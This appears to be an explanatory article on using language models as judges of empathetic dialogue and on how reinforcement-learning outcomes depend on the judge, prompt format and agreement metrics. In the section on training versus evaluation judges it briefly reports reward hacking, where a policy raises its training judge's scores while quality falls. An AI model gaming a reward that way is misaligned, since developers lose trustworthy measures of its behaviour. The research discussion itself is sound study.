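# Using a language model to judge open-ended dialogue, and how far reinforcement-learning results depend on the judge chosen

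## How a language model scores a conversation and how the score trains another model

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grades text written by another. Developers use it to assess qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a reply to an anxious user was empathetic, natural or helpful. The grades can be used purely as a measurement or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries several answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades it is called the judge. When the grades are the reward, they determine what the policy learns, so it matters whether training with a different judge would produce the same result.

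### Why dialogue has no answer key

A program can check arithmetic or run code against tests, but conversation has no equivalent check. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, call empathetic dialogue non-verifiable because a good reply can take many forms and no single one is correct. They add that the same user may want reassurance at the start of a conversation, understanding a little later and practical advice by the end, so a reply that suits the sixth turn could be clumsy at the second.

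Researchers once tried to score dialogue with tools from machine translation, which count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) showed why that fails in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. In their example, one speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. The chatbot's reply is sensible, but it scores zero on BLEU, the standard word-overlap measure, because it shares no words with the reference.

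The same study compared such measures with human ratings. On casual Twitter exchanges, the best word-overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with people's scores. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none showed a significant correlation. But when the researchers split the raters randomly into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good, even without an answer key.

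### From human raters to prompted judges

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the policy tries, and human raters are slow and expensive. The first widely used solution was the reward model, which is trained on human preferences to output a single number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, had them rank alternative outputs, and trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. They then used its scores as the reward for training OpenAI's GPT-3. The contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

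*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, then replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments, while people still labelled helpfulness. The researchers showed the model two replies to a harmful request and asked which better satisfied a written principle, using only about ten principles in all. The model's choices became training data for a preference model (another name for a reward model), and only that preference model gave the policy its reward.

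Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and gave the practice its first systematic test. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and the researchers compared the verdicts on their answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the first turn, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The study also found biases, including a preference for longer answers.

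These results gave the method credibility, but they don't cover all of its later uses. MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding as well as writing and roleplay, and the raters gave one overall preference rather than judging qualities such as empathy separately. The chatbots were also finished products, and none had been trained specifically to be rated highly by GPT-4.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a prompted model's scores directly as the reward in training. The judge rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of those numbers weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 yields 6.5. One reason for this approach was that a reward model learns from the early policy's replies and becomes less reliable as training makes the policy's replies less like them. For helpful dialogue, human evaluators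 preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model. The researchers also estimated that labelling by language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

A reward model and a judge differ mainly in where their scoring standard is stored. A reward model learns its standard from raters' preferences and stores it in its weights, so changing it means collecting new preferences and training again. A judge takes its standard from a prompt that anyone can read and edit. Many recent judges apply a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, to each output. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make the result depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them. Some papers use "judge" for both kinds of model.

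### One reply through the training loop

In an example from *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Emily, a 32-year-old stay-at-home mother, writes, "my baby is sleeping. it's so peaceful and quiet in this house."

The policy, here the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first samples a set of replies to Emily's message, known as a rollout group. Some may be breezy, like the model's reply before training, which said "Oh, how wonderful!" and asked about her plans for the quiet time. Others may take into account that a rare quiet moment implies many tiring ones, as the trained model's reply did when it called the moment "a little bittersweet".

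The judge then scores each reply. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, with written criteria and a five-point scale. It separately scored how well the policy's preliminary analysis captured Emily's state of mind, how well the reply expressed that understanding, and how Emily would probably receive it. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and took their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.45 and an ordinary average of 0.58. A further score lowered the result for flattery and padding, leaving one number for each reply.

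Next the algorithm has to turn these numbers into instructions for changing the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

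where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of that group alone. A positive advantage marks a reply that beat its siblings.

Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's weights. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, summarises the rule as making replies above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. A clipping term limits how much one update can gain from changing the probability of any word. In the basic version, every word of a reply receives the same advantage, so if a reply to Emily opens with an insight and ends with a platitude, both become more likely or both become less likely. The update uses only the judge's score and ignores any explanation the judge writes.

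The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 examples in under six hours and paid less than $30 for the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for much longer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They sampled eight replies per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. Some of their judges reason at length before giving a score, and hosting these took as many processors as training the policy.

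The arithmetic for the single reply in Emily's case also works for whole conversations. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes a system that samples several complete dialogues from one starting point, adds each dialogue's turn-by-turn rewards to a reward for its emotional course, and computes advantages from the totals.

### What the advantage keeps of the judge's score

Suppose two judges score the same four replies to Emily from 1 to 10. The first gives low scores that are spread widely, while the second gives high scores that are close together.

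| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Second judge's score | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Advantage under either judge | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | | |

Both judges give each reply the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the reply's probability by the same amount. Each of the second judge's scores is four more than half the first judge's score. Subtracting the mean removes the added four, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the halving. The same holds for any two judges whose scores differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier.

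Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes. Under GRPO, much of that shift doesn't affect the policy, but changes in the order or relative spacing of the scores do. If a third judge scored the four replies 2, 4, 4 and 10, the advantages would be −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The two middle replies, which had zero advantage under the first two judges, would now become less likely.

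A judge's harshness cancels out only if it applies equally to every reply in the group. A judge that is harsh only on short replies will teach the policy to write long ones. The criteria must also stay the same within the group. Huang and colleagues generate a new rubric at each turn of a conversation, but use it for all the replies they compare at that turn. A judge can also be so harsh that it no longer distinguishes between replies. If all four replies get a 1, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group contributes next to nothing to learning. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *EmoLLM* add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Probability-weighted scores like those of Lee and colleagues help because they separate replies that would tie as whole numbers.

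Nearly tied scores such as 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1 produce exactly the advantages in the table, so a gap of 0.2 points, which may be only noise in the judge, changes the policy as much as a gap of four points.

The cancellation also fails for some ways of building a reward, because GRPO standardises the reward only after its component scores have been combined. In the Emily example, the harmonic mean combines three scores, so generosity on one of them can change which reply ranks highest. The same researchers also deducted a fixed amount for every word fragment beyond a length limit, and this deduction has more effect when a judge's scores are close together.

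### Training judges and evaluation judges

A training judge provides the scores used as the reward during reinforcement learning, while an evaluation judge scores the policy only to measure it. Using the same model for both is cheapest, but the resulting score is then weak evidence of quality, because training has favoured replies that this judge scores highly. A higher score at the end shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the policy became more empathetic or just found phrasings that this judge overrates. Raising the score without raising quality is known as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues observed it in general instruction-following tasks. When the training judge did not reason before scoring, its scores kept rising while those of a stronger, separate judge began to fall.

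Cost pushes developers towards weak judges, especially for training, because the training judge has to score every reply in every group. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a training judge of only 3 billion parameters because calls to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost too much. Rubrics raise the cost further, since checking eight replies one at a time against seven or eight criteria takes about sixty judge calls per prompt.

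It is fairly simple to use different judges for training and evaluation. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the training judge and three other models for evaluation, although one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from the same family and may share some of its tendencies. Wang and colleagues had 68 people do the evaluation instead of language models. On conversations like Emily's, participants preferred the trained policy to the original for empathy 62.5% of the time. They were evenly split on empathy when comparing the trained policy with one trained using a general-purpose reward model.

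Researchers can test how much a result depends on the judge in several ways. In a retraining comparison, they train the policy again with a different training judge and keep everything else fixed. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for science questions in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using judges of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In a rescoring comparison, researchers leave the trained policy unchanged and score it with evaluation judges that gave it no reward. They can also replace the training judge partway through a run, so that the policy carries what it learned under the first judge into training under the second.

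## Writing the judge's instructions and choosing the form of its verdict

A judge consists of a model and its instructions, and the same model can give quite different rewards when the instructions change. Researchers comparing two judge models therefore need to settle the instructions first, or they will mix the effects of the model with those of the instructions. Most controlled tests of these choices use single-turn questions in medicine and science, or long research reports, so applying their results to dialogue takes some guesswork.

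### Scoring replies singly or in pairs

A pointwise judge reads one reply and scores it, while a pairwise judge reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss subtle differences between two answers. When they excluded ties, though, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on first turns equally often in either form. Pointwise scoring produced more ties.

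The main drawback of pairwise judging is its cost. In a group of $n$ replies, each reply can meet $n-1$ others, and counting that way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Four replies make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and sixteen make 120, so if the judge compares every pair, doubling the group roughly quadruples the judge calls. A pointwise judge that gives each reply one overall score needs only 4, 8 or 16 calls.

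A knockout tournament among eight replies takes seven comparisons (four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final), while comparing every pair takes 28. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran several shuffled tournaments per group and gave each reply a point for every win. With eight replies, three tournaments take 21 comparisons. Tournaments don't always save judge calls, however. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a version of another scheme, ArenaRL, that needs 14 matches but 28 judge requests for eight replies.

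Yang and colleagues also tested how the form of the verdict affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and changed only how they converted the judge's verdicts into rewards. Before this training, the model scored 32.13 out of 100 on their benchmark.

| Reward | After first pass through the data | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per reply | 38.60 | 32.14 |
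| Rubric scores per reply | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| All pairs compared | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The top row of results is the best of ten tournament settings, which ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 after the first pass, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. The model that graded the reports was also the training judge, so the figures show which reward best raised that judge's scores. Another pointwise method, which standardised the scores for each criterion separately before adding them up, did as well as comparing all pairs, reaching 50.71 after the second pass. Some of the benefit credited to pairwise judging may therefore be available without comparisons.

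A pairwise reward also gives no measure of progress. Some reply wins even if all eight are poor, and the average win rate stays the same however much the policy improves. Yang and colleagues therefore needed a separate evaluation to see whether training was working.

### One overall score or a rubric

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide for itself how much empathy counts against, say, clarity. A rubric puts that decision in writing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula for turning a rubric into a reward. For a single reply, it is

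$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. Undesirable behaviour gets a negative weight, and the denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect reply scores 1.

Suppose a rubric for Emily's message gives 5 points for recognising the tiredness behind the quiet and 3 for sounding like a friend, and subtracts 2 for advice she didn't ask for. A stiff reply that recognises her tiredness but offers unwanted advice earns 5 − 2 = 3 of the 8 available points, so its reward is 0.375.

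Negative criteria, which describe faults, are easy to misapply. For the criterion "is overly verbose", the right verdict on a concise reply is false, because the behaviour is absent. A judge that marks the criterion true because the reply is good would penalise the reply for a fault it doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues put this example in their prompt. They also told the judge to require every part of a multi-part criterion, but to treat anything introduced by "such as" as optional.

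The report-writing experiment modestly supports using rubrics. Rubric scores worked better than a single overall score under standard GRPO, but the two gave almost equal results under a variant of the algorithm (37.51 and 37.38).

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from empathetic dialogue. A judge scored replies for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. The combined score made up a third of the reward, alongside checks on the reply's format and on whether the policy had named the user's emotion correctly. Compared with training a 7-billion-parameter policy on example dialogues alone, adding this reward raised empathy only from 3.74 to 3.79, but raised persona consistency from 4.39 to 4.64. Training with a reward model instead left empathy at 3.10. A different model, GPT-5-mini, evaluated the replies on the same five criteria,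 so the evaluation would not have detected a loss in anything the rubric leaves out.

Separate criteria also let researchers remove one and see what changes. Wang and colleagues, who trained the policy in the Emily example, did this and compared the results on EQ-Bench3, an emotional-intelligence test scored by a language model. The full reward gave an overall score of 66.6 out of 100. Without the criterion for understanding the user's state of mind, the score was 62.3, while without the one for expressing that understanding, it was only 0.4 points below the full-reward score. Removing the penalty for flattery and padding raised the warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered the overall score to 64.9, so a judge asked only about warmth would have counted the change as an improvement.

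### True or false, or a rating from 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the remaining prompt choices, using medical and scientific questions. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight replies per question. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results. They evaluated each trained policy on either two medical tests or two science tests, matching the subject of its training questions. Two policies, two judges and four tests give 16 matched comparisons for each prompt choice.

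The reference judge checks one criterion per call, writes a short critique and then answers true or false. Each experiment changed one of these features and left the others unchanged.

| Option | Best in how many of 16 | With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge (of 8) | With GPT-OSS-20B as judge (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 rating, against true/false | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Verdict then critique, against critique first or no critique | 12 (two shared) | 8 (one shared) | 4 (one shared) |
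| One call per criterion, against one call for all | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The argument for ratings is that they produce fewer tied rewards. With four equally weighted true/false criteria, a reply can earn one of only five rewards, so a group of eight replies must contain ties. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 allows 41 totals.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of eight replies, in which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 (53.6%) are tied. Under GRPO, the six tied replies each get an advantage of about +0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. These advantages train the policy to avoid the worst reply but give it no signal about which of the six good ones is best.

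Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Their effect on the trained policies is less certain. If ratings made no difference, they would still come out ahead in ten or more of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time by chance, and many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. One of the clearer gains came with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, where the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 (standard deviations 0.007 and 0.014). Ratings helped mainly with the stronger judge, perhaps because a weak judge can't use the extra points on the scale consistently.

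### Critique before or after the verdict

Making a judge explain its reasoning before deciding seems to help in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 6 of 20 when it first worked through the problem itself.

On the medical and scientific questions, however, the best policies mostly came from judges that gave the verdict first. With the smaller judge, this order was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique that leads it to the wrong verdict. With GPT-OSS-20B, the order mattered much less.

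Their explanation accounts for only part of the result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't change it. Yet asking for that critique gave higher scores than asking for the verdict alone in seven of eight comparisons, with one tie. The difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Either way, it is a reason not to read much into small differences between judge prompts.

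### One call per criterion or one call for all

A judge that reads the whole rubric at once needs eight calls for a group of eight replies, while checking each criterion separately takes about sixty.

The saving came with more ties, especially for the smaller judge. When it scored Qwen3-1.7B's answers to science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. The share of groups in which all eight replies got the same reward, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Presenting all the criteria together also made this judge more lenient, and more so for criteria near the start and middle of the list than for those near the end.

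Even so, the trained policy's score fell only slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547 on ResearchQA and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other science test. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, each method won two of four comparisons. Using a single call looks like a reasonable way to save computation with a capable judge, but riskier with a judge of 3 billion parameters.

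### Better judgments did not always train better policies

Zhang and colleagues also checked judgments of replies collected during training against the consensus of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and subject. Yet training on its ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

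This is possible because an error that shifts every rating in a group equally cancels out under GRPO, whereas a judge that correctly answers "true" for two replies gives them the same score even if one is better.

The number of ties is also a poor guide to which form of verdict trains the better policy. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties than putting the critique first in all four combinations, but the policies trained that way scored higher in all eight comparisons. In one medical run with GPT-OSS-20B, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%, but the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical test, barely changed (0.261 and 0.262).

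The accuracy figures have limits. The reference verdicts came from three language models, not doctors or scientists, and one of those models also graded the trained policies. Accuracy also means something slightly different for each form of verdict, because a rating that is one point off still gets 90% of the credit. But the mismatch between accuracy and training results is large enough that a developer can't choose a judge prompt from its accuracy alone. It is safer to train a small policy with each candidate prompt and compare the results.

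### Scoring each turn or the whole conversation

In dialogue, unlike in single-turn tasks, the judge can score either each reply as it comes or the whole conversation at the end.

In either case, the judge's prompt needs to include the earlier turns. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn exchange into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes about what the assistant had said earlier. Showing it both complete conversations and asking it to focus on the second question greatly reduced these errors.

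Scoring each turn makes it easier to tell which reply deserves the credit. All the replies in a group answer the same conversation history, so differences in reward come from the replies. The criteria can also change with the user's needs, as in Huang and colleagues' turn-by-turn rubrics. But a turn-level score can miss delayed effects. For example, practical advice may sound helpful at the second turn but cause an upset user to withdraw by the fourth.

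A score for the whole conversation includes those delayed effects but spreads the credit evenly. If a conversation with one clumsy reply ends well, GRPO makes the clumsy reply more likely too. Averaging turn scores doesn't solve this. *MUSE* (2026), which trains a model to imitate users, averages its turn scores into one reward per conversation, so turns scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 all count as 0.6. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) also trains a user simulator but keeps the turn scores separate. It takes the group's mean and standard deviation from the conversation averages, then computes an advantage for each turn, so the turn that scored 0.3 would get a lower advantage than the other two.

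In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) continued the conversation after each candidate emotional-support reply with a simulated user for up to three turns, and rewarded the improvement in that user's emotional and cognitive state. Their policy averaged 79.09 on these user-state scores, against 66.88 for RLVER, which rewards the whole conversation at once.

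That gap can't be attributed to scoring turns alone, because RLVER's reward covers only emotion and the test used the same simulator that trained the new policy. When the researchers had the replies themselves rated for supportive skill on a five-point scale, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 2.74 and 2.70.

### An outside judge or the simulated user's own feelings

Most of the judges described so far assess a reply from outside, but Bo and colleagues took their reward from the state of a simulated user. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had earlier done the same with the user's mood alone. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen attentively. After each reply from the policy, the model works through a fixed list of questions. It considers what the reply was trying to express, whether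 it suits the person's intention and how the person would feel, then writes a change in mood between −10 and +10. The program adds that change to a running emotion score from 0 to 100, and the user answers accordingly. The reward for the whole conversation is

$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the emotion score at the end.

This design is attractive because it rewards the effect on a particular person. A thoughtful plan of action might impress an outside judge but do little for someone who only wanted to be heard. On the researchers' own test, which also used DeepSeek-V3 as the user, training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

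These emotion rewards depend on a language model's judgement, although Wang, Ma and colleagues call them "verifiable" and "deterministic" because each change follows from stated reasoning about the person's character, goals and conversation so far. Readers can inspect that reasoning, which is more than most reward models offer. In mathematics, however, a verifiable reward means that a program can check the answer against something independent of any model's judgement. Here, only the addition and the division by 100 are mechanical. The language model that plays the user also acts as the judge, deciding whether a reply deserves +8 or −3.

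Their experiments show how much the result depends on the simulated user's instructions. They built a more demanding user that hides its intention more strictly and responds well only when a reply meets its actual goal. Given the same conversations and replies, the original user's mood improved 52.4% of the time and the demanding user's only 33.1%. Policies trained with the demanding user did worse on the original test, scoring 66.4 instead of 79.2 when they reasoned before replying, and 19.8 instead of 61.7 when they didn't. The demanding user also revealed less about itself, so the experiment changed the conversation as well as the scoring. Even so, if the reward were verifiable in the mathematical sense, rewriting the user's instructions would not change the verdict on the same reply.

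A reward can also combine an outside judge with a simulated user. Wang and colleagues included an estimate of Emily's own reaction in their reward, and removing it lowered the result on EQ-Bench3 from 66.6 to 65.6. On the same benchmark, the published RLVER model scored 61.8, only 1.7 points above the untrained model. RLVER used different training data, and EQ-Bench3 and RLVER's own test measure different things, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But the much larger gain on RLVER's own test is clearly due in part to the simulated user that did the scoring.

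## Checking the judge against human raters

Before using a judge's scores as a reward, developers need to know whether those scores match what people think of the same conversations. They can collect several human ratings for each conversation in a sample, then measure how well the raters agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with them. The judge's agreement with the raters should be compared with the raters' agreement with one another. A judge that matches human raters 70% of the time is doing badly if they match each other 90% of the time, but well if they match only 65% of the time.

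### Choosing the conversations and the raters

The sample should resemble what the policy will write during training, because a judge can agree with people about one kind of text and not another. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) found a clear case in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*. At each of 23 turns in a scripted negotiation exercise, they paired the scriptwriter's reply with one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Each of the 38 participants saw about half the turns, chose the reply that fitted better, and later rated both replies for naturalness, overall quality and four other qualities. At 20 of the 23 turns, most participants preferred the human-written reply.

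Four language models then rated the same replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality had the highest correlation with the participants' ratings, at 0.519. The correlation was 0.632 for human-written replies but −0.001 for model-written ones. A policy in training produces only model-written text, so a developer who had validated this judge on human-written replies would not have found out that it couldn't reproduce participants' ratings of the kind of text it had to score.

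Showing the judge six rated replies from the same conversation raised the overall correlation to 0.659 and largely removed the weakness on model-written text. But the researchers picked this prompt because it did best on this one scenario, so it may do worse on another. They also tried asking the judge to choose between the two replies instead, 50 times per pair. How often it chose each reply matched the participants' preferences about as closely (0.656).

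For GRPO, the sample also needs several replies to the same message, because the algorithm compares replies only within a group. A judge that can distinguish a good conversation from a terrible one may still be unable to rank eight competent replies to Emily, and ratings of unrelated conversations don't test that ability.

Including some replies whose quality is known in advance helps check whether human raters understand the task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) added random replies and reworded human replies to the ones they wanted rated. The raters scored the random replies lowest and the reworded ones highest, which suggests they understood the task.

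Raters should also work without seeing the judge's reasoning. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, raters read the judge's evidence before deciding, which may have pulled their answers towards the judge's. The judge agreed with the raters on 82.6% of pass-or-fail decisions, while the raters agreed with each other on 79.3%.

The choice of human raters also matters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The language models came closer to the experts than the crowdworkers did. If the study had used only crowdworkers as the standard, a fairly good judge might have looked poor.

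### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 replies good or bad and agree on 80 of them.

| | Both choose "good" | Both choose "bad" | Disagreements | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
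|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls 50 replies good | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Each calls 80 replies good | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own proportion of good and bad labels but assigned them at random. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

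$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the second row, random labels would both be "good" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both be "bad" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because the judge catches 40 of the 50 replies that the person called bad in the first row but only 10 of 20 in the second. A judge that called every reply good would still agree with the second person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and the policy could learn nothing from it in training.

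When a label is very rare, a handful of replies can change kappa a great deal. For this reason *SPASM* (2026), which looks for an uncommon fault in simulated conversations, gives percentage agreement alongside kappa for its human raters. For its judges it also gives precision, the share of faults flagged by the judge that people confirm, and recall, the share of faults flagged by people that the judge also flags.

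On a rating scale, plain kappa treats a one-point disagreement as seriously as a four-point one. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them. Krippendorff's alpha does something similar, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Its formula is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same reply, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. If $D_o$ is 0.5 and $D_e$ is 2, alpha is 0.75.

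Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. A judge that scores every reply two points higher than people do has a rank correlation of 1 with them, although the two never give the same score. Since GRPO cancels a constant shift, rank correlation among replies to the same message is closer to what training uses than exact agreement is. But it doesn't measure the spacing between scores, which also affects the advantages.

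Different measures of agreement can give quite different impressions of the same ratings. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics rated 100 replies from conversations about health misinformation. After rounding to the nearest half point, the judge's overall quality score matched the students' average 73% of the time. Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa, was 0.55, and the rank correlation was 0.72.

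*MELISSA* argues that judges have more trouble using the scale than telling good from bad. It compares judges with experts on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system. Learning each judge's typical bias from human ratings and correcting for it reduced the error by more than half, and a corrected GPT-4o-mini did better than an uncorrected Claude 3.5. If this finding holds for other kinds of dialogue, it is encouraging for training with GRPO.

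But a large drop in error doesn't prove that the judge ranks well. Suppose experts rate four interviews 3, 5, 5 and 7, and a judge gives all four an 8. Its average error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 from each score cuts the error to 1 point, but the best and worst interviews still get the same score. A developer who plans to train on the scores should check the ranking directly.

A judge can also be good enough for evaluation and too noisy for training. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compares coding assistants that work with a user through conversation. On coherence, the judge agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of only 0.51 across 360 dialogues. But where the human ratings showed a significant difference between two systems, the judge ranked the pair the same way 84.3% of the time. Evaluation averages scores over many dialogues, so errors on single dialogues partly cancel, but in training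 the judge has to score each reply on its own.

### Why the 80% figure from 2023 doesn't carry over to dialogue

The best-known result is still Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Agreement was 85% for first turns with ties excluded. If the first and second answers won about equally often, that corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of roughly 0.7.

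Much newer models did far worse on a different task. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several people and found kappas of about 0.11 to 0.17. With two equally common labels, the judges would agree with people only 55% to 59% of the time. They detected when a conversation drifted far off topic, but they favored lines that sounded like an AI assistant over natural dialogue. A policy trained with such a judge would probably learn to write courteous paragraphs in a group chat, even when a two-word joke would fit better.

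The type of conversation seems to explain much of the gap. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on MT-Bench and on a new collection of 600 everyday conversations between students and chatbots, which five language researchers had rated.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench pairs | Agreement on everyday pairs | Rank correlation on MT-Bench | Rank correlation on everyday conversations |
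|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 78.2% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Grok-3 | 91.9% | 79.4% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.6% | 79.7% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.2% | 80.7% | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The pairwise figures leave out ties. Every judge's agreement with human raters was at least ten points lower on everyday conversations than on MT-Bench, and its rank correlation was also much lower. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation hardly changed, at 0.63 to 0.71 on MT-Bench and 0.67 to 0.69 on everyday conversations. This may be because a few very bad conversations, which any judge can spot, keep the Pearson figure high even when the judge orders the rest poorly. Finer distinctions among the remaining conversations matter more as a policy improves.

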